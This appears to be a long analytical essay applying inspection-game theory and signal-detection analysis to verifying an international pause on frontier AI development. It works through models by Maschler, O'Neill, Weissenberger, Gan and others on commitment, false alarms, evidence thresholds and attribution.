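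According to the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose work Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise, a heavier penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate. In the example, if sanctions reduced a caught cheater's payoff by a further 1.0, the first state would cut its inspections from 40 to 27 per cent of periods, and the other would still cheat in 16 per cent. In the version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, a higher fine does reduce violations, because the inspector keeps the money and so has more reason to inspect. The equivalent between states would be a penalty that compensated the victim. In the example, halving the cost of inspections to 0.025 would halve the cheating rate.

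False alarms make the inspecting state much more reluctant to inspect. Suppose one in ten inspections of a compliant state wrongly finds a violation and restarts the race. Inspecting a compliant rival then lowers the inspecting state's expected payoff by 0.2, of which 0.15 comes from the risk of ending an agreement that both sides are keeping. The inspecting state will take that risk only if it thinks cheating is quite likely, and in equilibrium the other state cheats in about 43 per cent of periods. If the false-alarm probability is 1 per cent per inspection, it cheats in 19 per cent of periods. These results assume that any finding automatically restarts the race, but they still illustrate the danger that a government may avoid looking for violations because it fears what it would have to do if it found one.

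These cheating rates are not forecasts, because governments do not usually decide at random whether to break a treaty, and a state that cheated once might continue in later periods. The model also assumes that the inspecting state cannot commit itself in advance, and this matters more than inspection quality.

### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

Maschler's second contribution was inspector commitment, which the literature calls inspector leadership. The inspector announces a probability of inspection in advance and binds itself to it. In the example without false alarms, suppose the first state commits to inspecting in 41 per cent of periods, slightly above the equilibrium rate of just under 40 per cent. The other state now gets 2.48 on average from cheating and 2.50 from complying, so it always complies. The inspecting state's average payoff rises from 2.20 to 2.48, while the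 other's stays at 2.50.

The commitment is the main deterrent. Without it, a state that expected its rival to comply would skip the inspection and save 0.05. The rival would anticipate this and cheat, which is why the uncommitted game contains cheating at almost the same inspection rate. Committing to slightly more than the equilibrium rate makes compliance strictly better than cheating, but von Stengel adds that the inspector need not exceed that rate. If it commits to exactly the equilibrium rate, the inspected party loses nothing by complying, and compliance is the only response consistent with an equilibrium of the commitment game.

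In practice, a state would want a larger margin, because it has to guess its rival's payoffs. If the rival valued control at 10, the announced rate would have to exceed 67 per cent. In the example, the first state would lose little by inspecting more than necessary. Even if it inspected in every period, it would get 2.45, more than the 2.20 it gets without a commitment. The case for extra inspections is weaker if they often produce false alarms, because each one risks accusing an honest state.

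A rival has more reason to believe the announcement if it covers on-site inspections rather than satellites or spies, because the rival can count visits but cannot see how many analysts are studying pictures of its data centres. Counting visits is still a weak check on a probability. If each period were a month, a promise to inspect in 41 per cent of them would lead to about 15 inspections on average in a 36-month pause. A state that kept its promise would still make 12 or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance.

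Maschler's solution was a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds both sides can check. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set the overall frequency of inspections and provide a public device to select them. For example, each government could submit a sealed number for every period, and the sum of the two would determine whether inspectors came, so neither side could rig the draw. The governments would have to open the numbers late enough that a cheater could not prepare for a visit, but early enough that evidence remained.

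The parties could also remove the financial incentive to skip inspections. In Gan's model, both countries pay for monitoring before they decide whether to comply, and neither gets a refund for skipping it. An independent inspectorate with a fixed budget and a duty to follow its schedule would have a similar effect. Avenhaus and Okada report that various international safeguards systems already notify the inspected party of their procedures in advance. But a state can still withhold funds from an inspectorate or refuse it entry, and no court can force a great power to keep inspecting a rival it has come to trust. An announced inspection plan is therefore credible only to the extent that abandoning it would harm the state that does so or be easily noticed.

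A firm inspection schedule also does little to deter cheating if the inspecting state will not act on what it learns. If political leaders were likely to ignore an awkward report, a potential cheater would expect a better chance of going unpunished, and the inspectorate would have to inspect more often to compensate.

Commitment becomes more complicated when the evidence is uncertain, a problem that inspection theorists took up with nuclear safeguards. *Inspection games in arms control*, a 1996 review, divides the research into three phases. In the second, researchers applied statistical decision theory to material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the nuclear material a plant should contain with what they measure. Measurements vary, so a small discrepancy may indicate theft or may only reflect measurement error. The third phase, from 1985, responded to new treaties on missiles, conventional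 forces and chemical weapons, and to failures of the nuclear non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

An inspector in this situation has to announce how it will judge evidence as well as how often it will look. Avenhaus and Okada model an inspector who does this, and find that with the right rule for judging evidence, the inspected state complies even though false alarms still occur. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that a zero-sum game cannot represent the choice properly, because both sides want to avoid false alarms.

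*Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, brought these strands together. It appeared as a discussion paper in 1995 and in the *Handbook of Game Theory* in 2002. The survey treats inspection as a statistical test whose subject is trying to beat it. Kolokoltsov and colleagues explain how the survey splits the problem in two. For each false-alarm probability, the inspector first finds the test that leaves the smartest cheater the smallest chance of escaping detection. Plotting detection probability against false-alarm probability for these tests gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The inspector then chooses a point on the curve, taking into account how each kind of error would affect both sides.

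### Being found out in models of an AI race

Researchers who model AI races have mostly used a simpler idea of detection. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies developers who choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. Unsafe work is faster and cheaper but may end in a setback in which the developer loses everything. An unsafe developer also has some probability of being found out in each round, and if it is, it earns nothing from its products that round. The model is evolutionary, meaning that developers tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best choice.

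In a short race, the chance of being found out makes almost no difference, because the final prize is so large that the lost sales hardly matter. With the values that Han and colleagues use, winning is worth 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds of safe work. Before allowing for setbacks, an unsafe developer competing against a safe one earns an average of 152.4 a round if it is never found out and 150 if it always is. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, safe work is better for the group once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 per cent, but developers learn to work safely only when the risk exceeds 78 per cent. Neither threshold depends on the chance of being found out.

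In a race of a million rounds, detection has a powerful effect, cutting the same unsafe developer's earnings from 2.4 a round if never detected to almost nothing if detected every time. But Han and colleagues find that when the risk of a setback is low in this model, closer monitoring can reduce overall welfare by discouraging useful innovation.

The results differ because a developer caught in the short race loses its sales but keeps its lead, so it can still win the prize. That remains true even if the penalty extends to every later round. Under a restraint agreement, timely detection lets the rival restart, so the cheater loses its chance of an unanswered breakout. The short-race result therefore doesn't rule out deterring a breakout through verification, but it does suggest that fines or bad publicity would be a poor substitute for the rival's ability to respond.

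Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, use the same chance of being found out but vary who competes with whom. Unsafe work becomes much less common when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, and changes little when everyone competes with the same number of neighbours. This could be relevant to an agreement among many companies, but a pause between two states has no such network.

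The race game of 2026, which both people and language models have played, does not include detection by a regulator. Pham and colleagues explain that in each round, an unsafe move against a safe opponent earns 2.4 and a safe move earns 1.0, and the only drawback of unsafe work is the growing risk of a setback. The payoffs match those of Han and colleagues when the chance of being found out is zero. Against a safe opponent, a safe move would earn as much on average as an unsafe one only if unsafe work carried a 58 per cent chance of losing the round's earnings, before counting the prize at the end.

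Nobody has measured the probability of detecting cheating in real AI development, so for now each modeller chooses a value. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that there have been few attempts to quantify the effects of AI regulation, and that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all race.

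## How the requirement rises during a pause

To deter a breakout in the example, monitors have to find about 32 per cent of breakouts in time. They have less time to find one in the twenty-fourth month of a pause than in the first. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a government that starts cheating later has more computing power and needs fewer months to overtake its rival.

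Gan's single-author working paper, dated November 2026, is mainly about this shrinking margin, the "clock" of its title. Its inputs are illustrative. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the content. Readers can check the conditions for deterrence with a calculator, but the dates at which the example's agreement fails also depend on a simulation and on assumed national values. Those dates help show which inputs matter, but they do not predict how long a treaty would last.

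### The least monitoring that deters and the most the parties will pay for

Monitoring intensity, m, is the rate at which monitoring would expose a continuing violation, in findings per month. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, so a quiet month makes a finding in the next one neither more nor less likely. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for w months is then exp(−mw), and the detection probability is

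p = 1 − exp(−mw).

Here w is the response window, the time between the start of the breakout and the point at which a response can no longer restore the other side's position. With no false alarms, the break-even condition for deterrence becomes

exp(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R.

Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

In the example, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, the countries need 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, a breakout would stay hidden for about 31 months on average, much longer than the window, but the countries would discover enough breakouts early to make cheating unattractive. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

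The upper limit comes from cost. Each country pays 27 for each unit of m, another illustrative number. Because it pays in advance, the cost has no effect on the temptation to cheat, but it does affect whether signing is worthwhile. A government will sign only if mutual restraint, after paying for monitoring, is worth at least as much as an open race. Monitoring can therefore be at most

m ≤ (C − R) / cost per unit = 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month.

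The requirement reaches this limit when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

The agreement can fail even when monitoring is within these limits. At 32 per cent detection, a government that pauses while its rival advances can expect a payoff of about 0.73, compared with 1.0 from racing. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will race despite having signed the agreement.

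### Why the response window shrinks

In the example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Both figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up takes longer than the length of the lead because much of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and must rely more on its own research.

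If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, its catch-up time would be

ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month, and u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own when the leader stops. For a six-month lead to take 12 months to close, u has to be about 3.9 and δ about 13 per cent. During a 24-month pause, computing power that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold. Since research speeds up with the square root of computing power, a follower that starts cheating in month 24 does its own research four times as fast as it could have at the start. That cuts u to about 1 and the catch-up time to about five months. Gan's full simulation, in which the follower's research also speeds up as its models improve, gives 5.74 months.

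The capability gap is the same on both dates, so tests of each side's best model would show no change. The dates differ in how fast a secret programme could move.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for it | Breakouts caught if monitoring never increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 32% |
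| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 28% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 | 24% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 17% |

The last column, calculated from Gan's figures, shows what happens if the inspectorate keeps its original intensity. By month 24 it would catch only one breakout in six, and cheating would be worth 2.8 on average, more than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. To keep deterring cheating, the inspectorate would have to more than double its intensity. The cost of maintaining deterrence reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, which equals the countries' entire gain from the pause. After that, signing up to another round of monitoring is worth less than the 1.0 from an open race, and the agreement is no longer supportable.

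A fixed deadline for detection fails for the same reason. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to find any breakout within a year, which is adequate at the start. If the follower begins cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower had already overtaken the leader 8.6 months after it began cheating. The treaty would need a deadline that shortens on a schedule.

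### What moves the date

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long the victim of a breakout needs to restart its own programme after a finding. Gan gives the last month in which the agreement is supportable:

| Cost per unit of monitoring | Restart at once | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| 27 (the example) | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
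| 54 | never | never | never |

In the example, the window shrinks by about a quarter of a month for each month of pause, so each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. A government might therefore want to keep its training clusters and research teams ready to restart, but the same preparations would help it break out of the agreement.

At half the cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then, the 36-month pause would end before a new cheater could catch up. The same reasoning suggests a shorter pause. If the example's pause were due to end after 25 months, a cheater who waited until deterrence failed in month 18.9 would need 6.9 months to catch up and would have only 6.1. The cheater could still narrow the gap, but Gan's game does not put a value on that. A shorter pause also leaves less time for safety research. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is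 7 per cent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 per cent with a 36-month one. Both figures assume that the first country to reach top-expert AI ends the danger from the other's programme. If the follower's programme also runs to completion, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

Gan also varies the two countries and the terms they agree:

| Change to the example | Last supportable month |
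|---|---|
| Borrowed ideas supply 61% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 8.0 |
| Borrowed ideas supply 41% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and borrows nothing | never |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
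| The leader would win 45% | 25.7 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Close rivals have the least time to respond. A follower's own research doesn't slow down as the follower approaches the leader, and it speeds up as the follower accumulates chips. A follower six months behind with the same computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would shorten the critical window to 3.45 months, so two such countries could at least begin an agreement.

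When the countries have equally capable AI, a cheater is ahead from its first day of work, so no monitoring can find it before it overtakes. Monitoring can then deter cheating only if a breakout has to build up a longer lead before it becomes decisive. The required lead also matters in the main example, where Gan fixes the window for a breakout by the leader at 12 months throughout the pause, even though the leader's chips also accumulate. If the leader's breakout would instead become decisive after the amount of progress it could make in 12 months at its original full speed, its window shrinks faster than the follower's, and the last supportable month is 12.4 instead of 18.9.

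Gan assumes that a pause preserves the shares of control that countries would win in a race, so a country that expects a smaller share also gains less from the pause. If the leader would win 55 per cent, the follower is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for inspections.

Matched safety research has the opposite effect. It makes mutual restraint safer, which lowers the temptation to break the agreement and raises the amount each country will pay, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to check the safety programme, but the research still extends the agreement if those checks add less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

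### When the threat to restart is not believable

All of these dates assume that the victim of a breakout will restart when it learns the truth. By then it has already paid for the monitoring, so it only compares R with S. Restarting is better if

(chance of surviving a race) × (share of control) × (value of control)

is greater than

(extra development cost) + (extra risk of catastrophe) × (value of survival).

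In the example, the first amount is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the second is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the threat is believable.

The same comparison explains why the threat is not believable at first under the risks in Gan's simulation. With an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, a victim could expect to recover control worth 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost alone. The countries would have to get through the first 6.1 months without a believable threat, and after that the agreement could be sustained only until month 10.4 at the example's monitoring cost.

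Gan also tries a milder case, in which a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe. The threat is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little by avoiding the race that the agreement can be supported only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

The danger of a race could also change during the pause. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, if a long agreement collapsed, the countries' accumulated computing power would make the resulting race much faster and more dangerous than one without any agreement. Gan's game keeps R the same throughout. If the chance of catastrophe in a race rose from 40 to 50 per cent, its formulas would put R at 0.7 and make the agreement supportable until about month 28, since a caught cheater would have more to lose. But above 53 per cent, R would fall below S, nobody would restart the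 race, and deterrence would disappear. Two governments that estimated the danger at 45 and 60 per cent would therefore disagree about whether the threat to restart was real.

For the same reason, the AI Futures Project wants a long agreement to include "mutually assured compute destruction", so that both sides' chips would be destroyed if the agreement broke down, leaving less computing power for a race. But a government might hesitate to carry out this threat too, because it would lose its own chips.

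### How far to trust the clock

A temporary lead may be worth much less than Gan's game assumes, since the leader in the simulation still reaches top-expert AI first. If only getting there first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by breaking out, and it would not matter that its catch-up time shrinks.

The size of the secret programme also matters, because it affects both how easily inspectors can find the programme and how long they have to look. Gan's follower cheats with its whole normal research programme, which would be very hard to hide for even a few months. People who design agreements often worry about smaller programmes. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains it, inspectors would locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors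 might have only a small chance of finding such a site each month, but they would have many more months to look. A standard therefore has to use a finding rate and a window for programmes of the same size. Combining a small site's finding rate with a large programme's 12-month window would demand far too much monitoring, and the reverse would demand too little.

Gan assumes that computing power quadruples each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports a similar rate for individual training runs, with the computing power used to train the most notable models growing by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. But the growth of secret research capacity depends on all the chips a country could turn to it. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year between March 2025 and December 2027. At that rate, research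 capacity would take about 41 months to quadruple instead of 24, and the agreement would last longer. Limits on new chips would also slow the growth of research capacity.

Algorithmic knowledge accumulates during a pause, as hardware does. Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by using the banned techniques. Gan's clock leaves this out. If it is a serious possibility, the window might close much sooner than the growth in chips implies, and counting chips would give little warning.

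The game also covers only one round of decisions, so a government that starts cheating cannot stop when inspectors get close, and nobody can renegotiate. Many future rounds might encourage cooperation, since cheating now would sacrifice the benefits of later restraint. But a government that expected the agreement to lapse in month 19 might start preparing to race in month 15. Gan does not model either possibility. Governments may also care less about later losses, and a catastrophe could strike before a finding arrives. Either would make a late finding less of a punishment, so deterrence would take more monitoring and the agreement would fail earlier.

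These dates also assume that monitoring only has to deter breakouts. Limiting successful breakouts to 5 per cent of attempts would require ln(1/0.05)/12, or about 0.25 findings a month, even with the full 12-month window. The countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month. For them to pay for enough monitoring to meet the 5 per cent limit, its cost would have to fall from 27 to about 6 at the start of the pause, and to below 3 by month 24.

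### Adding false alarms

Gan assumes that every finding is true and visible to both sides, and says that false findings could make cooperation harder. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, adds false findings to Gan's game.

Suppose a compliant country still has a 10 per cent chance of a wrongful finding that ends the pause and starts an open race. Complying is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, so its advantage over racing falls from 1.5 to 1.35. The temptation to cheat rises from 0.383 to ln(2.2/1.35), or 0.488, and the highest rate of findings a country will pay for falls from 0.056 to 0.050 a month. The critical window is then 9.8 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length in roughly month 8 on Gan's schedule of catch-up times, so these false alarms shorten the agreement by more than half.

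| Chance of a wrongful finding over the pause | Equivalent monthly chance over 36 months | Critical window (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 5% | 0.14% | 8.2 | about 13 |
| 10% | 0.29% | 9.8 | about 8 |
| 15% | 0.45% | 11.6 | about 2 |

If the risk of a wrongful finding is above about 16 per cent, the agreement cannot start. These figures count only wrongful findings against the country that is deciding whether to cheat. If each country separately faces a 10 per cent risk, a pause between two honest countries has an 81 per cent chance of surviving. Both would then pay less for monitoring, the critical window would rise to about 10.8 months, and the pause could be sustained only through about the fourth month.

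Even this is probably too generous, because it assumes the false-alarm probability stays the same however hard inspectors look. More power readings, site visits and intelligence reports give them more chances to misread something innocent. To keep deterring a follower through month 24, inspectors would have to inspect twice as intensively. If false findings doubled too, complying would be worth less, and deterrence would require still more monitoring. Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before making an accusation, but then they would miss more real violations.

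## Choosing how much evidence justifies an accusation

Monitors of a pause would rarely get clear evidence of whether a state is complying. They might learn that a data centre drew a third more power than its owner declared, that a shipment of chips arrived two weeks late and that an engineer refused an interview. Each could have an innocent explanation, but together they may look suspicious. The amount of evidence required for an accusation determines how often monitors miss violations and how often they accuse a compliant state.

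### The identification curve

Suppose monitors combine everything they learn during the pause into a single score, and accuse a state if its score exceeds an evidence threshold. Compliant states' scores vary around an average of 0 and cheaters' scores around an average of 2, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. (These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.) The threshold then determines both error probabilities:

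| Evidence threshold | False-alarm probability (f) | Detection probability (p) | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 16% | 55 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 20 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50% | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 69% | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 93% | 0.4 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a given score is if the state is cheating than if it is complying.

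The ROC curve, or identification curve, plots p against f for every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where monitors never accuse anyone and both probabilities are 0, and ends at the top right, where they always accuse and both are 100 per cent. If the evidence were uninformative, p would always equal f and the curve would be a diagonal line. Perfect evidence would make the curve run straight up the left side and then along the top. One system is better than another if its curve lies above and to the left of the other's.

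The slope of the curve equals the likelihood ratio. If monitors lower the threshold from 2.0 to 1.9, they newly accuse only the states that score between 1.9 and 2.0. The detection probability rises by the share of cheaters in that band, and the false-alarm probability rises by the share of compliant states in it. Dividing the first increase by the second gives the slope, which is also the likelihood ratio of the evidence in the band. As *Chapter 7 Proper ROC models* points out, this result doesn't depend on the bell curves. If monitors accuse on the strongest evidence first, each further step relies on weaker evidence, so the curve flattens towards the right. Lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2.0 adds 19 percentage points to the detection probability and less than 2 to the false-alarm probability. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 adds only 9 points to the detection probability and 15 to the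 false-alarm probability.

Nobody knows the real curve for AI verification. Seismologists can draw one for nuclear tests from records of explosions and earthquakes, although few of those records involve an attempt to hide a test. Where evidence depends more on human judgement, O'Neill (1991) suggests in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that using the curves to clarify ideas may be more realistic than using them to make decisions.

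The deterrence condition selects the usable part of the curve. With the payoffs in Gan's example, it is roughly

p ≥ 0.32 + 0.68f,

which is a straight line from 32 per cent on the left side of the graph to the top right corner. The curve in the table crosses this line at a threshold of 2.46, where p is 32 per cent and f is 0.7 per cent. A stricter threshold fails to deter cheating. A laxer one deters it, but with more false alarms than necessary. If a government insisted on 95 per cent detection for the sake of assurance, the threshold would have to drop to about 0.36, and the false-alarm probability would be 36 per cent. Two compliant states would then have only a 41 per cent chance of completing the pause.

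Better evidence reduces both false alarms and missed violations. If the evidence were weaker, and cheaters' scores averaged 1 instead of 2, the strictest threshold that still deterred cheating would have a false-alarm probability of 10 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent, and monitors would need to detect 39 per cent of violations.

### The accusation rule

The curve describes the test but not the government that uses it. To decide whether to accuse, a government also needs to know how likely cheating was before the evidence arrived, and what it stands to gain or lose. Call the prior probability of cheating q and the likelihood ratio of the evidence L. Bayes' theorem then gives

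probability of cheating, given the evidence = qL / (qL + 1 − q).

In the simplest version of the pause, accusing means restarting the race. The accuser's four values are then:

| | The rival is cheating | The rival is complying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse | 1.0 (R) | 1.0 (R) |
| Do not accuse | 0.6 (S) | 2.5 (C) |

A correct accusation gains 0.4 and a wrongful one loses 1.5. Accusing is worthwhile if the odds of cheating, given the evidence, exceed the loss divided by the gain, or 1.5 / 0.4 = 3.75. That corresponds to a probability of 79 per cent. In terms of the evidence itself, the rule is

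accuse if L > (1 − q)/q × (loss from a wrongful accusation)/(gain from a correct one).

The result depends heavily on the four values. A government that considered foreign domination a disaster, with S at −20, would gain 21 from a correct accusation and should accuse once the probability of a violation reaches only 7 per cent. Two allies could therefore agree on every fact in an intelligence report and still disagree about whether to end the pause.

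They could also disagree because they started with different priors. Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of violations and has a 5 per cent false-alarm probability. If the prior is 5 per cent, then 50 of every 1,000 states tested are cheating, and the test catches 45 of them. It also wrongly flags about 47 of the 950 compliant states. A positive finding therefore has only about a 49 per cent chance of being correct.

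| Prior probability of cheating | Probability after a positive finding |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 95% |

Two governments could both reason correctly and still reach opposite conclusions if one had trusted its rival and the other had expected it to cheat. A government with the example's payoffs should not restart the race when the probability of cheating is 49 per cent. For a positive result to justify restarting it from a 5 per cent prior, the same test's false-alarm probability would have to fall to about 1.3 per cent. A negative result is much more informative, since it lowers the probability of cheating from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

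### Why the prior changes with the test

The 5 per cent prior may not hold, because the rival can react to it. If a government won't act on a finding because it is only 49 per cent sure, the test won't deter the rival, which will cheat more often. That raises the prior and makes findings more credible. With the example's payoffs and no commitment on either side, the result is a mixed equilibrium in which the rival cheats 17 per cent of the time and the government acts on 37 per cent of positive findings.

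The government could instead commit to acting on every finding. The rival would then comply, since 90 per cent detection is far more than the example requires. But if the rival always complies, every finding is a false alarm, and the government has promised to restart a race over evidence it knows is wrong. O'Neill doubts that a government would keep such a promise unless something forced it to, so he leaves commitment out of his model.

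O'Neill was responding to American officials of the 1980s who wanted verification to produce as little ambiguity as possible, a goal set in 1981 by Eugene Rostow, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. O'Neill shows that a better test can leave its user less certain. In his model, an observer sees a test result and decides whether to accuse an inspected state. The observer gets 1 if it doesn't accuse an honest state, −1 if it misses a violation, and 0 if it makes an accusation, whether or not the state cheated. It should therefore accuse when it is more than 50 per cent sure that the state cheated. The inspected state gets 0 if it complies, −1 if it cheats and is accused, and a value between 0 and 1, known only to itself, if it cheats and is not accused.

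| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" reading if the state is cheating | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" reading if the state is complying | 20% | 10% |
| Probability that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of cheating after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

A "guilty" reading from the improved test is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5. But cheating is now so risky that few states try it, so the observer strongly expects innocence before seeing the reading. In both columns, the state cheats just often enough to leave the observer undecided after one of the readings. This is the "innocent" reading with the poor test and the "guilty" reading with the improved one. The observer acts on that "guilty" reading only 62 per cent of the time.

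The observer's expected payoff still rises, from 0 to about 0.77 using the payoffs O'Neill lists. (His table has 0.73 and 0.89, which do not follow from those payoffs.) An official who chose between the two tests by how confident an alarm made him would choose the wrong one.

In O'Neill's second example, a better test slightly increases cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The original test gives a "guilty" reading for 44 per cent of cheaters and 20 per cent of compliant states, and the improved test for 46 and 10 per cent. The figures imply an observer so averse to missing a violation that it will accuse when it is only about 9 per cent sure. With the original test, it sometimes accuses even after an "innocent" reading. The new test's main improvement is that it gives fewer "guilty" readings for compliant states, and the observer responds by accusing more cautiously. False alarms fall from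 23.8 to 10.3 per cent, but detection also falls, from 46.7 to 46.2 per cent, so the inspected state cheats more.

This result depends on O'Neill's figures, which imply that a wrongful accusation does not harm the inspected state, so only the detection probability affects its decision. That assumption does not suit a pause. With Gan's payoffs, false alarms also affect the decision. The drop in false alarms would lower the detection probability needed for deterrence from 48 to 39 per cent, so the original test would fail to deter cheating and the improved one would succeed.

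O'Neill also finds that if cheating becomes harder or more expensive for reasons unrelated to the test, states cheat less and the observer should demand more evidence. For example, if a government had to hide a power station to carry out a breakout, monitors would have good reason to be more sceptical of weak signs that a breakout was happening.

### Rivals who cannot be deterred

A government may not know whether its rival responds to incentives. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models this for a limit on the size of nuclear tests. The rival may be a violator that cheats regardless of monitoring, a complier that never cheats, or a deterrable state that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Unlike O'Neill, Weissenberger assumes that the inspecting government can commit to a threshold of evidence for making an accusation.

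If the rival is quite likely to be deterrable, the government should set the threshold where deterrence just succeeds. Otherwise, it should give up on deterrence, treat the prior as fixed and follow the accusation rule. The two thresholds can differ widely. In the scoring example, the accusation rule sets the threshold at 3.13 when the prior is 5 per cent. Monitors then detect only 13 per cent of violations, far fewer than deterrence requires.

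Weissenberger also suggests setting the threshold slightly below the exact deterrence point. If the threshold is slightly too high, a rival that could have been deterred starts cheating and the government's payoff drops abruptly, whereas a threshold that is slightly too low only adds a few false alarms. In the scoring example, lowering the threshold from 2.46 to 2.0 would raise the detection probability from 32 to 50 per cent, and the extra false alarms would reduce the value of complying by about 0.02.

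When is it better not to verify at all? Leave out the possibility that the rival is a violator. If the government verifies at a threshold that deters, it loses C − R whenever there is a false alarm. If it never accuses anyone, it loses C − S whenever the rival is deterrable, because that rival will cheat. Verifying is therefore better if

(chance that the rival is deterrable) × (C − S) > f × (C − R).

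With the example's payoffs and a 10 per cent false-alarm probability, a government should verify if it sees more than an 8 per cent chance that its rival is deterrable. This threshold ignores the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs 0.86, as it does in Gan's example with a 12-month window, and the false-alarm probability is only 0.7 per cent, the threshold rises to about 46 per cent. A government that was fairly sure its rival wanted the pause for its own sake could then reasonably choose not to monitor.

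Even so, a government that already had a monitoring system would usually do better to make accusations only on very strong evidence than to ignore the evidence. Weissenberger finds that ignoring it is strictly best only if challenging a violation would do nothing to reduce the damage. In a pause, this would mean that restarting the race left the victim no better off than waiting. If the rival is very likely to cheat whatever the monitors do, the best policy may be to accuse it every time, which amounts to having no treaty.

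### When the culprit is uncertain

Monitors can also detect real cheating but blame the wrong party. An unregistered cluster of chips in a third country might belong to either party to the pause, to a company acting alone, or to a government that never signed. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this problem for cyberattacks. In its model, one defender faces several potential attackers, sees uncertain evidence, and retaliates against those it considers sufficiently likely to be guilty.

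If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender blames it for a larger share of attacks. The others come under less suspicion, so they attack more too. American authorities accused Russian military intelligence of using North Korean internet addresses to hide its attack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. A country with a reputation for cheating could provide the same cover for the other members of a restraint agreement. If the agreement monitored only its most suspect member, the others would find it easier to break.

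In this model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. Detecting more attacks does too, as long as the extra detections don't make the culprits harder to tell apart. But Baliga and colleagues use a hypothetical case with Iran as the defender to show how better detection can weaken deterrence. At first, Iran detects two-thirds of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect the remaining third, but those look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer be confident about who is behind apparent Saudi attacks, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran less sure who is behind the apparent Israeli attacks too. In the end, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity, up from 80 per cent of opportunities for Israel and half for Saudi Arabia.

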